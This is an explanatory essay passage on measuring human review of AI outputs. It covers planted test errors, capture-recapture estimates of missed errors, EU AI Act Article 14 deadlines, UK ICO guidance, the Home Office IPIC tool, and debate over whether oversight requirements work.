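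The fakes also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the ratings suggest that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle. In other images, a gun sat on top of a small purse, an unlikely place to hide one. The share was 65% for fakes among loose items in a tray but only 8% for fakes in bags. If screeners learn to spot such signs, the hit rate partly measures how well they recognise fakes. The 34% may overstate the problem, because the raters knew that every image contained a fake and were looking for flaws. They rated only 14% of the images as artificial overall.

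An office could make the same mistake by changing Supplier B's total in a table but not in the paragraph below it. A checker would notice the mismatch without opening the bids. A planted error should be repeated consistently throughout the memo, as a chatbot's own errors often are.

Airports can also measure how hard each fake is to spot. At the airport in the study, the system had shown each threat picture an average of 376 times in a year, so the researchers could calculate how often screeners missed it. An office could at least give the same flawed memo to several checkers before concluding that one of them is careless.

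Airports use fake threats so that screeners see threats more often, which should keep them alert. Their hit rate is therefore that of people who expect to see a threat fairly often. An office can't easily keep up that expectation, and staff whose employer plants 40 errors one year and none the next may go back to missing more errors.

### Two checkers and the errors neither found

An office that doesn't want to deceive its staff can count real errors instead, for example by having an expert check finished work, as an editor did in the newsroom study described in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*. But this misses any errors the expert doesn't notice.

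An office with two checkers can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a later catch has marks. Software engineers have applied it to faults in code.

Suppose two colleagues check the same set of memos without talking to each other. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The first colleague found 6 of the second's 10, so her catch rate seems to be about 60%. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general,

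estimated total = (first checker's errors × second checker's errors) / errors both found

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Between them they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. With numbers this small the estimate is loose. A rough 95% interval for the total runs from the 16 they found to about 25, so there could be none left or nine.

The method assumes that an error found by one checker is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Their lists therefore overlap more than the method assumes, and because the estimate is divided by the overlap, it comes out too low. Suppose the memos contain 25 wrong figures, which each checker catches 80% of the time, and 25 missing costs, which each catches 20% of the time.

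| | Each checker finds | Both find | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 20 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Missing costs | 5 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| All errors together | 25 | 17 | 37 | 50 |

The checkers find 33 different errors. The combined estimate is that about 4 remain, but the actual number is 17. Estimating each kind of error separately solves the problem in this example, although an estimate based on a single error that both checkers found would be very unreliable in practice. No version of the method can count errors that neither checker could have found, such as a charge that appears in none of their documents.

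The estimate also comes out too low when checkers talk to each other, just as it does when they notice the same things. The three lawyers in *Lacey* compared notes and submitted the same ten corrections. From any two of those lists, the formula gives a total of exactly ten, with none left to find, however many errors there really were. If an office instead gives its checkers different jobs, for example one on prices and one on contract terms, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Dividing the work may well catch more errors, but the office would have to plant errors to measure how well it works.

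### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that makes human review compulsory. Its Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

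The evidence so far suggests that making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. When Mosier and Skitka's team trained professional aircrews about it, the crews still made the same errors. The current text of Article 14 names automation bias, contrary to the forum post's claim that it doesn't acknowledge such problems, but it sets no catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the article, and these could define what counts as effective.

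A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" matters because a second check often turns out to be a conversation between the two checkers. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

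None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change came into force on 27 July, days before the old deadline.

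| Type of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

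UK data protection law puts extra conditions on significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation may be tempted to add a person for appearance's sake. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* warns that rubber-stamping doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. Reviewers have to weigh the recommendation, look at all the input data and have the authority to disagree. The standard is sensible, but an organisation can't tell from its files whether its staff meet it.

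### Reasons for saying no, but not for saying yes

Some review systems make agreeing easier than disagreeing. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which migrants' cases staff should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have more time to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

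Having to explain rejections in writing makes checking less attractive to a reviewer, just as having to fix errors does for a prompter. It can also influence the decision after a check. An official with a long backlog who thinks a recommendation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right can accept it with a click or spend five minutes explaining why they rejected it.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Having no targets removes one kind of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more effort than accepting it. Privacy International doesn't report how often officials accept recommendations, or how often they should have rejected them. The documents are good evidence that the design encourages rubber-stamping, but not that officials do it.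 The consequences of errors could be serious. The training materials mention bail conditions and deportations, and thousands of people's records have contained a wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

Asking reviewers to explain only their rejections can help a developer learn what the tool gets wrong. People also often reject good advice, as they did in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, and having to explain a rejection might make them reconsider. The design makes more sense when the AI is clearly more accurate than its reviewers and a wrong acceptance does little damage, which doesn't seem true of deportation.

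Good record-keeping can easily create the imbalance. In its audit guidance, the ICO tells organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. Elsewhere it asks them to log reviewers' decisions and what they considered, which could include agreements, but a busy manager might implement only the first instruction. Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring reasons for both answers. An office without time for that could ask for reasons on a random 5% of decisions, whether the reviewer agreed or overrode.

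Reviewers may also check some kinds of AI result more carefully than others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. If a company reads only the applications its AI scores highly, it will find some of the weak candidates the AI overrated but almost none of the good ones it scored too low. To find those, the company would need someone to read a sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores.

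### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like these can do harm. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. If so, the requirement creates "a false sense of security", which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial system, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. An agency that would never let an algorithm decide on its own who gets bail conditions may accept one if an official reviews its decisions, even if the review changes nothing.

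Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Supporters of human oversight rate it more highly. Corrêa's *Better together* draws on research in several disciplines for three claims linking oversight to fairness, including that it can reduce errors and bias, and that it makes somebody accountable by giving the task to a person. The accountability claim doesn't fully answer Green, because he thinks this kind of accountability is part of the problem. For example, a named reviewer who had 90 seconds per case can easily be blamed for a system that somebody else bought.

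The claim about errors is a better reply, because Green's premise is too sweeping if it means people can never oversee AI. Tao's students rejected more flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons, and tiebreakers improved overall accuracy in Berger's simulations. But researchers designed those arrangements carefully and measured them, which is what Green wants agencies to do. Supporters of oversight could accept his demand for evidence and still believe that review can work.

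They might still object that a small council can't run a trial for every piece of software, and that public approval of each one could take longer than the software lasts. Planting errors is cheaper. An agency could plant 40 errors in a pilot before it signs the contract, and publish how many its reviewers caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. If they caught only 4, requiring their signature would protect hardly anyone.
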